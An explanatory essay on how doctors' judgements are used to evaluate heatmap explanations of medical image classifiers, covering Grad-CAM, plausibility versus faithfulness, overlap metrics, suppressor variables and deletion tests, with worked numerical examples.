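# Expert judgement as a test of explanations in medical AI

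## How medical image classifiers are explained and how doctors are asked to judge the explanations

A medical image classifier is a computer program that assigns an image, such as a chest X-ray, to a category, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia. Most are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical settings determined by training rather than chosen by a person. Neither developers nor doctors can tell from these settings why the model gave a particular answer. Developers therefore often add an explanation, meaning any output they offer to show why the model gave its answer, and ask doctors whether it looks right.

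In a typical case, a classifier labels a chest X-ray abnormal, and other software marks in red the regions that supposedly counted most towards the label. Here the red is on the lower part of the right lung. A radiologist sees a hazy patch in the same place and says that the overlay looks right. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* gives the usual reason for showing her the overlay: it could reveal whether the model relies on the areas that physicians examine or on irrelevant spots. Her remark confirms that there is a hazy patch under the red, but it doesn't establish that the patch produced the label or that the label is correct.

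Developers build most classifiers by supervised learning, which Szabo, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2022) describe in *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging*. People label examples, a training procedure fits the model to those labels, and the developers hold back a test set to evaluate the finished model. Szabo and colleagues want the test images to come from independent groups of patients, because performance tends to drop on data from elsewhere. One cause is a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not a sign of the disease, such as a hospital's marker on the film. Test images from the same hospital carry the same marker, so a model that relies on it can still score well.

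The labels themselves come from a reference standard, the source of the answer that researchers count as true. It may be a biopsy, later follow-up of the patient or a panel of readers. If the labels are radiologists' readings, a model that matches them perfectly has reproduced the radiologists, mistakes included. If they are biopsy results, the model can be right where radiologists are wrong, and it may get there through features that radiologists do not use. Explanations usually have no reference standard of this sort. No biopsy shows which pixels drove an output, and so, as Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *The XAI alignment problem*, observe, researchers commonly let human explanations stand in for the truth. (XAI is short for explainable AI.)

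*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi et al., 2026), a framework by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, lists heatmaps, similar cases and counterfactuals among the forms an explanation can take. The coloured overlay on the chest X-ray is a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which colours each part of an image by its supposed influence on the model's output. An explanation by similar cases would instead show the radiologist earlier X-rays that resemble this one. A counterfactual image is a version of her X-ray altered just enough to change the output, for example with the hazy patch thinned until the label changes to "normal". Other methods report named concepts, which are terms from the doctor's own vocabulary such as "enlarged heart", and estimate how much each one contributed to the output. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can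 explain its output in a sentence or two.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Many of the heatmaps that doctors see come from Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced for everyday photographs. It works on convolutional networks, in which layer after layer of small filters scans the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. In the last convolutional layer the patterns are fairly complex, yet each grid still records roughly where in the image they lay. For a chest X-ray the steps are these:

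1. Run the X-ray through the network. Keep the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and the raw score $y^c$ for the class of interest, here pneumonia.
2. For every cell $(i,j)$ of every feature map, compute the gradient, which measures how much the pneumonia score would change if the number in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over the $Z$ cells of each feature map. This gives one weight per map, large if more of that filter's pattern would push the pneumonia score up:

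$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and replace negative totals by zero (the function ReLU does this), so that only evidence for pneumonia remains:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

5. Stretch the resulting grid to the size of the X-ray and display it as colour.

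The grid is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 pixel image. The smooth edges on the screen come from interpolation, which adds no finer measurement. The weights are also approximate. Selvaraju and colleagues call them a partial linearization of the later part of the network, which means that they approximate a complicated relation as a straight line near the image being explained. No step uses information about anatomy or what a doctor would find relevant.

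A heatmap only marks a location in the image. Jin and colleagues describe what a doctor has to add when a heatmap highlights part of a brain tumour and the model's answer is "high grade". She has to recognise that the highlighted region shows enhancement (it brightens after an injection of contrast dye) and know that enhancement indicates a high-grade tumour. If the reasoning seems sound to her, that is partly because she supplied these two steps herself.

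### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what a human expert would expect or accept, and faithful if it correctly describes what drove the model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language-processing software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticised many researchers for confusing the two and argued that human judgement measures only plausibility. In an example from Lago and colleagues, a plausible heatmap for pneumonia marks the areas of the lung where a radiologist would expect signs of the disease. A radiologist can judge this from the heatmap without examining the model.

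A written explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a system with an extra component that learns to generate text explanations from ones people wrote. If added to the chest X-ray classifier, such a component could write "opacity in the right lower zone" because radiologists write that way, even if the classifier's output depended on something else. The same concern applies to models that produce an answer and a reason together. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive without capturing the computations that influenced the output.

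In the reverse case, an explanation is faithful but implausible. Suppose the classifier has learned to associate one hospital's marker with pneumonia, because that hospital treats the sickest patients, and the heatmap correctly highlights the marker. No radiologist would accept the marker as a sign of pneumonia, but the fault lies with the model, not the explanation. Jin and colleagues raise a more difficult case, in which the heatmap marks tissue outside a brain tumour and the model has found a real link between that tissue and the tumour's grade that researchers have not yet discovered. Here the model is not at fault either, but a doctor who doesn't know about the link may well reject the tissue as evidence, just as she would reject the hospital's marker.

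### Marking beforehand and rating afterwards

Experts can serve as judges without ever seeing an explanation. Radiologists outline the region that they consider important, and software later compares the outline with the heatmap. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU). If $E$ is the set of pixels in the expert's region and $H$ the set that the heatmap marks, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|E \cap H|}{|E \cup H|}$$

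If the expert's region has 400 pixels, the heatmap marks 500, and 300 pixels belong to both, the union is 400 + 500 − 300 = 600 pixels and the score is 300/600 = 0.5. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no overlap. Different kinds of disagreement can produce the same score. A heatmap of only 200 pixels, all inside the expert's region, also scores 200/400 = 0.5, though it marks nothing outside that region. The score also depends on a cut-off, because a heatmap fades gradually and someone has to decide how strong the colour must be before a pixel counts as marked. Selvaraju and colleagues used 15% of the maximum when they turned heatmaps into boxes around objects.

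The pointing game is more lenient. It comes from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), again a paper on everyday photographs, and it uses only the strongest point of the heatmap. If that point lies inside the marked region it is a hit, otherwise a miss, and

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

With 150 hits on 200 X-rays, the accuracy is 0.75. A heatmap can score a hit without covering the whole region the expert outlined. In the example with 300 shared pixels and an IoU of 0.5, the heatmap's strongest point could be among those 300 pixels, which would be a hit, or among the 200 outside the expert's outline, which would be a miss.

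Pointing-game scores mean little without a baseline. In the original paper, always pointing at the centre of the picture scored 69.5% on one collection of photographs and 27.7% on another with more crowded scenes. Medical targets can be far smaller. *Toward Reliable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* applies the game to retinal photographs, where the chance of a random hit equals the lesion's share of the image. That share is 0.09% for microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) and 1.62% for all the annotated lesion types together. An accuracy of 30% would therefore be far below the baseline on the first collection but far above chance on the retinal photographs.

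The other way to use experts is to show them the finished explanation and ask them to judge it. Maliagkani, Georgalas and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification*, did this for OCT, a scan that shows the retina in cross-section. One ophthalmologist and one AI specialist first screened 100 heatmaps from each candidate method for visual quality and for colour in anatomically implausible places. Three methods passed, and 21 specialists then scored their heatmaps on a five-point scale for how well the highlighted region agreed with the model's diagnosis. Maliagkani and colleagues state that the findings reflect "clinical plausibility rather than direct model interpretability". The design supports this, because a method whose heatmaps often highlighted implausible places could be eliminated in the first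 round even if those places had driven the model's output.

Researchers ask about more than agreement with the diagnosis. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, looks for clinicians' views on whether an explanation is understandable, whether they trust it, whether it affects their decisions, whether they can act on it and which kind they prefer. A doctor could answer all of these questions without knowing what happened inside the model.

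Some teams use both kinds of judgement. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images, each first without its Grad-CAM heatmap and then with it. This is a reader study, an experiment in which clinicians assess cases under different conditions. The radiologists commented on whether the marked regions matched clinically significant tumour areas, whether the model had missed anything worrying and whether it had highlighted irrelevant features. The researchers also scored the heatmaps against lesions that radiologists had drawn, and found a mean IoU of 0.72 and a pointing-game accuracy of 0.91.

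Estimates of how often developers consult experts vary by field and by who did the count. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a systematic review, found that clinicians or other experts had reviewed the explanations in 28 studies (45.9%), while six studies compared explanations with marked regions or used similar location-based tests. *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders* cites earlier work that found medical experts verified plausibility in only 8% of studies, while another 5% combined expert review with computed scores. The estimates may differ partly because the counts used different definitions of expert review.

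### What the check is for

Selvaraju and colleagues describe three uses for explanations, depending on how an AI system compares with people. When the system is weaker, explanations help researchers find its failures. When it is about as good, they help users decide how far to trust it. When it is much stronger, as in chess or Go, people could learn from its explanations. Each situation has a counterpart in medicine, and a doctor's judgement that an explanation looks right has a different value in each.

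Whether a model relies on a shortcut, such as a hospital's marker in the image, is a question about the model as a whole. Doctors are well placed to help answer it because they know that the marker has nothing to do with pneumonia. A doctor's objection to a heatmap can reveal a shortcut, but her approval is reassuring only to the extent that the heatmap would have shown the marker if the model had been using it.

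A doctor treating a patient has the narrower question of whether to trust the model's diagnosis in this case. Explanations can help her decide only if they look less plausible when the model is wrong. Jin and colleagues therefore want developers to aim for a high correlation between an explanation's plausibility and the quality of the model's decision.

Checking heatmaps against what doctors expect works poorly when the aim is to learn something new about disease. The valuable heatmaps are then the ones no doctor would have drawn in advance, and a developer who discards heatmaps because they look wrong may discard these too.

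Published studies do not always separate these purposes. In *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram to distinguish cavotricuspid isthmus dependence from other atrial tachycardia*, Sau, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) trained a network on electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity that pose the same problem as images. The network had to distinguish a common form of atrial flutter, in which the current circles through a particular strip of tissue in the right atrium, from other fast atrial rhythms. The distinction matters because ablation, which destroys tissue in that strip, succeeds more than 90% of the time. The reference standard was an invasive study of the heart. On 57 test patients, the network was right in 86% of cases, compared with a median of 79% for nine electrophysiologists (heart rhythm specialists).

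The authors then made heatmaps, using a plain gradient method instead of Grad-CAM. In their examples, the heatmaps highlighted the P waves, which record the activity of the atria, and not the parts of the tracing that record the ventricles. The authors called these "the expected sections" and wrote that the result gave greater confidence that the model could be applied clinically. As an example of the shortcuts they had in mind, they cited a network that had learned to associate surgeons' skin markings with melanoma.

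This is of some use as a check for shortcuts, since a network that relied on the ventricles to classify a disorder of the atria would be suspect. But the expected region can also contain a shortcut. In the full set of patients, 67% of those with the other rhythms had already undergone an ablation, compared with 7% of those with the common flutter. If earlier ablation leaves a trace in the P waves, a network that detected the old procedure could produce the same heatmap. The paper gives no evidence that this happened, but the heatmap cannot rule it out.

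The heatmaps would have been little help with individual diagnoses. Sau and colleagues also published examples that the network got wrong. In one, the colour fell heavily on the ventricular part of the tracing, which they suggest may explain the error. In the others it fell elsewhere, as it had when the network was right.

The specialists may have had something to learn from the network. It disagreed with their consensus on 19 of the 57 test patients and was right about 11 of those 19. But the researchers could not tell from the heatmaps which features of the waves' shape the network used, or which of the ECG's twelve leads mattered most.

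## Why an expert's approval is weak evidence: the theoretical argument

Suppose an explanation of a model's breast cancer diagnosis highlights the patch of tissue that a radiologist finds suspicious. She will probably trust the diagnosis. If the explanation instead highlights something she knows is unrelated to cancer, she may dismiss the whole model. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) use this example to describe what people hope to get from explanations, then argue that neither reaction is safe. They accept that expert judgement is important but object to using it as the only validation, whether experts mark images beforehand or rate explanations afterwards, because experts can accept wrong explanations and reject correct ones.

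The paper spells out how the wrongful rejection comes about. Data may contain complex statistical patterns that a model exploits and that nobody has described yet, and an expert who sees a correct explanation based on such a pattern has no reason to believe it. (Real cases of this kind exist, and a later section covers them.) For the acceptance of wrong explanations, Haufe and colleagues rely on other people's research into human bias, such as J. D. Trout's work on how people can feel that they understand an explanation that is in fact incorrect. In terms of the chest X-ray classifier, the possibilities are these:

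| | Looks right to the expert (plausible) | Looks wrong to the expert (implausible) |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the model correctly (faithful) | The model used the hazy patch, and the heatmap marks the patch. She rightly accepts it. | The model used a real sign of disease that doctors don't know, and the heatmap marks that sign. She wrongly rejects it. |
| Describes the model incorrectly (unfaithful) | The model used something else, but the heatmap marks the hazy patch. She wrongly accepts it. | The heatmap marks empty background that had no effect on the output. She rightly rejects it. |

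A heatmap can land on the hazy patch by accident. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) gives the example of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture. Its output can look like a plausible explanation even though it has no connection with the classifier. On a chest X-ray, it would trace the heart, the ribs and any patch dense enough to have a border, which is roughly where a radiologist looks. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, cites a warning that people who view such edges risk confirmation bias, the tendency to accept what agrees with their prior beliefs and discount what does not.

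The hospital's marker is hard to place in the table. If the model relied on the marker and the heatmap shows this, the explanation is accurate, even though the radiologist is right to distrust the model. If she says only that the heatmap "looks wrong", she could mean that the model is unreliable or that the explanation is inaccurate.

### Where the distinction comes from

The two axes of the table came into this debate from research on language processing. In their 2020 paper, Jacovi and Goldberg credit the definitions to earlier authors, including Bernease Herman in 2017, and trace the phrase "faithful interpretability" back to 1985. They added the rule that a test of faithfulness should not involve any human judgement of the explanation's quality.

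The theoretical argument has two parts. First, people cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model, because if they understood the model that well, they would not need the explanation. Second, an answer key written by people reflects what the model should have done, whereas an explanation also has to account for the model's mistakes. If a classifier reports pneumonia in a healthy patient, the faithful explanation points to whatever caused the error, but a radiologist asked to outline the pneumonia on that X-ray would find none.

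Their worst case is a plausible but unfaithful explanation shown to someone who will act on it. They imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation describes the model's reasoning. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) raises the same concern for medicine and adds that plausibility depends on the user's knowledge and biases. One doctor can therefore accept a heatmap that another rejects, even though the model is the same.

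Jacovi and Goldberg's rule is a little too strict as a statement about evidence. A doctor cannot see into the model, but her approval could still be indirect evidence of faithfulness, as a cough is evidence of a cold, but only if she approves faithful explanations more often than unfaithful ones.

### What an approval is worth in numbers

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 heatmaps are faithful, so the probability that a given heatmap is faithful is 0.5 before anyone looks at it. Suppose also that 60% of the unfaithful heatmaps look right, because their colour tends to fall on organs and edges. Experts then approve 300 of the 500 unfaithful heatmaps.

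Suppose also that the model always uses signs that the experts know, and that they approve 90% of the faithful heatmaps, or 450. Among all approved heatmaps, the share of faithful ones is

$$P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{450}{450 + 300} = 0.60$$

Approval has moved the probability from 0.5 to 0.6, which is not much for a panel of specialists.

Now let the model use known signs in only half of the cases. The experts approve 90% of those 250 faithful heatmaps, or 225, and reject the other 250 because the marked regions mean nothing to them. The share becomes

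$$P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{225}{225 + 300} \approx 0.43$$

Approval is now evidence against the explanation, and rejection is evidence for it. The experts reject 275 faithful heatmaps and 200 unfaithful ones, so a rejected heatmap is faithful with a probability of about 0.58.

The experts are equally competent in both versions. They know the same signs and approve 90% of the faithful heatmaps that show them. Only the model differs, and the experts cannot tell from the heatmaps which kind of model produced them. With these numbers, approval counts in favour of an explanation only if the model uses known signs in more than two thirds of cases (0.6 divided by 0.9).

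That share will depend partly on the reference standard. A model trained on biopsy results has more opportunity to learn signs that experts don't know than one trained on radiologists' readings, so an expert's approval is likely to be the weakest evidence about the models that might outperform doctors.

### Suppressor variables

Even when no undiscovered sign of disease is involved, a correct heatmap can look wrong because it highlights a suppressor variable, a feature that carries no information about the target by itself but helps a model remove noise from one that does. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so the same reading can be ordinary in one patient and worrying in another who is decades younger. A model that uses age to correct for this predicts the disease better than one that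 uses blood pressure alone.

Their Example A reduces the situation to two features. The target $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, say ill or healthy, and

$$X_1 = Y + H_1, \qquad X_2 = H_2$$

Here $H_1$ and $H_2$ are random noise with variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ and correlation $c$. $X_1$ contains the signal plus noise. $X_2$ contains only noise, but it is partly the same noise, so a model can use $X_2$ to estimate how much of $X_1$ to disregard. The best possible classifier adds up the two features with the weights

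$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

and reports "ill" if the total is positive. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, illustrate the problem with variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. Then $c\,s_1/s_2 = 0.8 \times \sqrt{0.8/0.5} \approx 1.01$, and the weights come to about 0.70 for $X_1$ and −0.71 for $X_2$. The feature that says nothing about the disease gets the larger weight in size.

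The weight on $X_2$ is justified because it improves accuracy. With these values, a classifier that uses only $X_1$ is right about 87% of the time, and one that uses only $X_2$ is right 50% of the time, which is chance. A classifier that uses both is right about 97% of the time.

In an X-ray, let $X_1$ be the brightness of the hazy patch and $X_2$ the brightness of healthy muscle at the shoulder. Pneumonia brightens the patch, while the exposure of the image brightens or darkens the patch and the muscle together. Muscle is equally bright, on average, in patients with and without pneumonia, so its brightness alone can't help diagnose the disease. But a bright patch is more suspicious when the muscle is dark than when the muscle is bright too, so the classifier subtracts $X_2$ from $X_1$. Radiologists also allow for exposure, but they wouldn't outline the shoulder if someone asked them to mark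 the pneumonia.

For a linear model like this one, a heatmap based on the plain gradient shows the model's weights. If it colours regions by the size of the weight, the shoulder is slightly redder than the patch. A radiologist would reasonably but wrongly suspect a shortcut.

Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a range of popular methods on the same two-feature problem and found that most of them, not just gradients, give the suppressor some importance. These include LIME, SHAP in its usual forms and integrated gradients, which all score how much each feature contributes to an output. Showing only the top-ranked features doesn't help, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

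Counterfactual images have the same problem. For a patient with $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 0$, who is classified as ill, the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary lowers $X_1$ to about 0.51 and raises $X_2$ to about 0.50. In the altered X-ray, the patch would be fainter and the muscle brighter by nearly the same amount. A doctor comparing the two images could easily conclude that muscle brightness is related to pneumonia.

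### Whether such a heatmap is wrong

Haufe and colleagues think the red shoulder is an error of the explanation method. By their standard, which they call the statistical association property, a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the target, and muscle brightness isn't. But if a faithful explanation is one that correctly describes what drove the output, the red shoulder looks faithful, since brightening the muscle alone would change the classifier's answer. A defender of these methods can say that they were only meant to describe the model.

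Haufe and colleagues answer that people who use explanations want to draw conclusions about more than the model. A doctor looking for shortcuts wants to know whether the shoulder is a false clue, and a scientist looking for new signs of disease wants to know whether it is a true one. The shoulder is neither, and the heatmap doesn't show this. This answer seems right for the medical uses of explanations. A description of the model alone is enough for a narrower task they also mention, in which a developer lists the features a model uses to discard the rest.

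Even whether a model "uses" a feature can depend on what the word means. In their Example B, $X_1 = Y - X_2$, and the best model adds the two features, each with weight 1, to get $Y$ exactly. The model therefore gives $X_2$ a nonzero weight, but its output is statistically independent of $X_2$, because adding $X_2$ only cancels the $X_2$ subtracted in $X_1$.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, found a similar gap in software that classifies texts. In the systems they examined, one component highlights some of the words and another makes the prediction from those words alone, so the highlighted words are faithful by construction. But the first component could determine the answer and encode it in what it highlights, for instance commas for one category and full stops for another. They checked for this by trying to guess the systems'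 decisions from the pattern of highlighting alone. For one system, which classified film reviews, this worked 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the system used such a code, but nothing in its design prevented it. A reader of the highlighted words would assume that their meaning had mattered.

Heatmaps can reinforce misreadings of suppressors. Wilming and colleagues describe a pathologist who looks for familiar patterns in a heatmap of a tissue sample and is tempted to ignore the rest, so the heatmap strengthens her existing beliefs. Conversely, Haufe and colleagues warn that because a suppressor's role in a model is stable, heatmaps may highlight its region in case after case, until doctors conclude that the region must contain information about the disease.

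CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a page from a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, treats misreadings of this type as a smaller problem. It warns that people will mistake what causes a classification for a cause in the real world, but expects healthcare practitioners to cope with the distinction once they know of it. A warning should stop a doctor from treating every red region as a sign of disease, but it doesn't help her work out whether a red shoulder in a particular image is a sign, a shortcut or a correction for exposure.

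### Why deletion tests do not settle it

One remedy is to test the model directly, without experts. In a deletion test, researchers remove or obscure the region that an explanation marks as important and measure how much the model's performance falls. If it falls a lot, they count the explanation as faithful.

In Example A, removing $X_2$ cuts the accuracy from about 97% to 87%. Wilming and colleagues use squared error instead, and by their formulas removing $X_2$ raises the error from about 0.23 to 0.48, while removing $X_1$ raises it to 1.25. The test ranks the informative feature, $X_1$, first, but it also confirms that the suppressor, $X_2$, matters to the model, so an explanation that coloured the shoulder would pass. This is true of the model, but it doesn't solve the doctor's problem, because performance would also fall if the researchers deleted a real sign of pneumonia or a hospital's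 marker that the model had learned to rely on.

Deletion also produces images that no X-ray machine would. Suppose a classifier works like Example B and corrects perfectly for exposure. A real change in exposure alters the brightness of the patch and the muscle together, so the output stays the same. A deletion test blanks out the muscle but leaves the patch unchanged. This breaks a relation that holds in every real image, so the correction fails and the output jumps.

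Some methods do give the suppressor exactly zero, and the ones that Wilming and colleagues identified all use the statistics of the training data as well as the model. The simplest, called Pattern, measures how each feature varies with the model's output. For $X_2$, the noise it shares with $X_1$ contributes $0.70 \times 0.51 \approx 0.36$ and its own negative weight contributes $-0.71 \times 0.50 \approx -0.36$, so the total is zero. A doctor shown the Pattern result would see colour on the patch and none on the shoulder.

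It is not known how often this matters in practice. The derivations concern a linear model with two features, and Wilming and colleagues do not expect real suppressors to be perfectly unrelated to the target. Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors are widespread in real data, but they give examples, such as age and lighting, rather than counts. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier study from the same group, found that various methods assigned importance to suppressors in simulated data, but notes that the size of the effect in applications is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. The mathematics does show that healthy tissue can appear red without either the model or the heatmap being faulty.

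### Plausibility as a goal

In a position paper with no new experiments, Jin and colleagues argue that an expert's approval becomes less informative, and possibly harmful, once developers start to aim for it. They adopt Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction and consider what happens when developers choose explanation methods because they resemble human explanations, or train them to do so.

Suppose a developer trains software to produce heatmaps that match neurosurgeons' outlines of brain tumours, and it learns to outline the tumour neatly on every scan. If the classifier then mistakes a low-grade tumour for a high-grade one, the heatmap will still outline the tumour neatly. When a person gives a sensible explanation, their conclusion is usually sensible too, and Jin and colleagues argue that users assume the same of machines. A surgeon who assumes this is more likely to accept the wrong grade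 than if she had seen no heatmap. If she notices that wrong answers come with equally good heatmaps, she may stop trusting the system even when it is right.

This also defeats the purpose of pairing a doctor with a model. The pair can outperform the model only if the doctor overrules some of its mistakes. If she accepts every answer that comes with a convincing heatmap, and every heatmap is convincing, the pair is exactly as accurate as the model alone.

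Validating the heatmaps for faithfulness first would solve only part of the problem. If developers keep a heatmap faithful and also push it towards the doctors' outlines, they are in effect pushing the model to base its decisions on the features doctors use. Jin and colleagues expect this to reduce accuracy in some cases. It would also make the model less likely to use signs that doctors don't know. An earlier user study by the same researchers suggests that doctors' preferences would add to this pressure, since neurosurgeons preferred heatmaps that left out some important features to ones that included unexpected features, because the unexpected regions were confusing to interpret.

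People other than surgeons have similar preferences. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research, reports that the likelihood of a cause is not strongly correlated with how useful people find the explanation, and that a simpler explanation may raise trust more than a likelier one. In their paper on highlighted words, Jacovi and Goldberg treat the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue. They argue that the user wants to understand the decision, while a system built for plausibility is designed to justify it. When the decision is wrong, they compare this difference to the one between an innocent mistake and a lie.

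*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, still lists plausibility as a desirable property because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. Lago and colleagues measured plausibility by how much explanations overlapped with marked lesions, and found that the method Ablation CAM did significantly better than Eigen CAM. They rightly present this only as a result about plausibility, since it doesn't show which method explains the model more accurately.

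In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, a rewritten version of the position paper, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) concede that plausible explanations can improve users' understanding and their trust in a particular decision, but conclude that the flaws of plausibility as a criterion outweigh these benefits. They propose instead making the form of an explanation familiar without restricting its content. A heatmap that also named the feature it marked would be easier for a doctor to follow, even if the feature surprised her.

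### When the expert's check still works

The most natural defence of the check is that experts can spot gross errors. Haufe and colleagues themselves cite a study in which explanation methods helped researchers discover that a watermark in the images was misleading a model. The arithmetic supports this defence if bad heatmaps look obviously bad. If the model in the made-up example still uses known signs only half of the time, but unfaithful heatmaps look right in 5% of cases instead of 60%, the experts approve 225 faithful heatmaps and only 25 unfaithful ones. Approval then raises the probability of faithfulness from 0.5 to 0.9. Rejection lowers it to about 0.37, which is a reason to investigate but does not settle whether the heatmap is faithful.

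The defence therefore holds for obvious failures, such as colour scattered over the background, but not for heatmaps that tend to highlight organs and edges whatever the model does. A doctor can catch a shortcut only if the heatmap is faithful enough to show it and the doctor can recognise the shortcut as irrelevant.

Even a hospital's marker can mislead her. If two hospitals see pneumonia equally often but one has machines that produce brighter images, the model may use the marker to correct for brightness, as a suppressor. The developers can check this by comparing the rates of pneumonia in their training data. (A model that depends on the marker could still fail at a third hospital, so the doctor's objection would be useful even if her diagnosis of the problem was off.)

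Another reply is that, faithfulness aside, plausibility may still track correct decisions. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a model is right in 85% of cases. If its heatmaps look right equally often whether the answer is right or wrong, a good heatmap leaves the probability at 85%. If they look right in 80% of correct cases and 40% of wrong ones, a good heatmap raises it to about 92% and a bad one lowers it to about 65%. That difference would help a doctor decide whether to order another test. Jin and colleagues want developers to aim for this kind of correlation.

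An explanation can help users judge whether a model's answer is correct without showing how the model reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system, even though every explanation would be false. Similarly, a doctor can use a heatmap's plausibility to decide whether to trust the answer for a single patient, provided that someone has measured the correlation between plausibility and correctness against a reference standard, on similar patients. That correlation doesn't support claims about how the model works. It also stops being useful if developers later tune the heatmaps to look good on every case, because the doctor can then no longer use them to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

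A defender of the experts can also point out that clinical knowledge rests on more than familiarity. Radiologists associate certain opacities with pneumonia because generations of doctors have compared images with what they later found in the patient. When a heatmap marks such an opacity, it agrees with a tested link to the disease, which is better evidence than agreement with a layperson's hunch. Haufe and colleagues allow for this by listing alignment with human knowledge among the secondary qualities to check, after correctness.

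This reply is strongest where a few well-tested signs account for most of what an image can reveal. An accurate model then has few alternatives to using those signs, so it probably uses known signs in well over two thirds of cases, and an expert's approval starts to count as evidence. Detecting a visible fracture is presumably closer to this situation than forecasting a patient's health in five years. The reply is weaker where doctors disagree. Two radiologists can reach the same diagnosis by different reasoning, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on the written reasons language models give for their answers, objects to measuring plausibility against a single human explanation when several may be valid.

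Doctors have good evidence that certain signs indicate disease, but nobody has checked whether most other patterns in an image do. Their knowledge therefore supports judging a region relevant much better than judging it irrelevant. It is also about the disease rather than the model, so a radiologist may be right that a hazy patch indicates pneumonia while the classifier bases its answer on another part of the image. To find out how often that happens, researchers need cases in which they already know the correct explanation, for example because they added an artificial lesion to the image.

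## Studies that use experts as the yardstick: drawn regions, ratings and rankings

Many published evaluations have no artificial lesion to check against, so the researchers rely on experts' outlines or ratings. These measure only plausibility, but the results are still useful because they show where heatmaps and experts differ and how much experts agree with one another.

### Heatmaps against radiologists' outlines

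CheXlocalize, a set of outlines drawn by radiologists, is a common reference point for chest X-rays. Researchers published it in 2022 with a test of seven heatmap methods on three designs of convolutional network. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding wherever they occurred on 668 X-rays, and three others then outlined the same findings. The second set provided a human score to compare with the heatmaps' scores, since even good radiologists don't draw identical outlines. The researchers left out pneumonia because they regard it as a clinical diagnosis rather than a radiological one.

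Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods overall, but on average its IoU was 24% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its pointing-game accuracy was 29% lower. It did worst on lung lesions, where its IoU was 76% lower. The networks recognised pacemakers, tubes and other devices almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97 (a measure of how well a model separates positive from negative cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet the heatmaps for these devices had a mean IoU of only 0.16, and their strongest point fell on the device in 36% of cases.

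Part of the problem is geometry. A Grad-CAM grid of 14 by 14 cells, stretched over an X-ray of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, has cells roughly 143 pixels wide. Suppose that a lesion measures 50 by 50 pixels and lies within one cell. A heatmap that marked exactly that cell and nothing else would have an IoU of

$$\frac{50 \times 50}{143 \times 143} \approx 0.12$$

even though no other cell could have been a better choice. This fits the pattern in CheXlocalize, where the overlap was lower for small findings and for those with elongated or irregular shapes.

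The overlap also tended to increase with the network's confidence, but only weakly (a rank correlation of about 0.29). A doctor who judged the network's confidence by how neat its heatmap looked would often be wrong.

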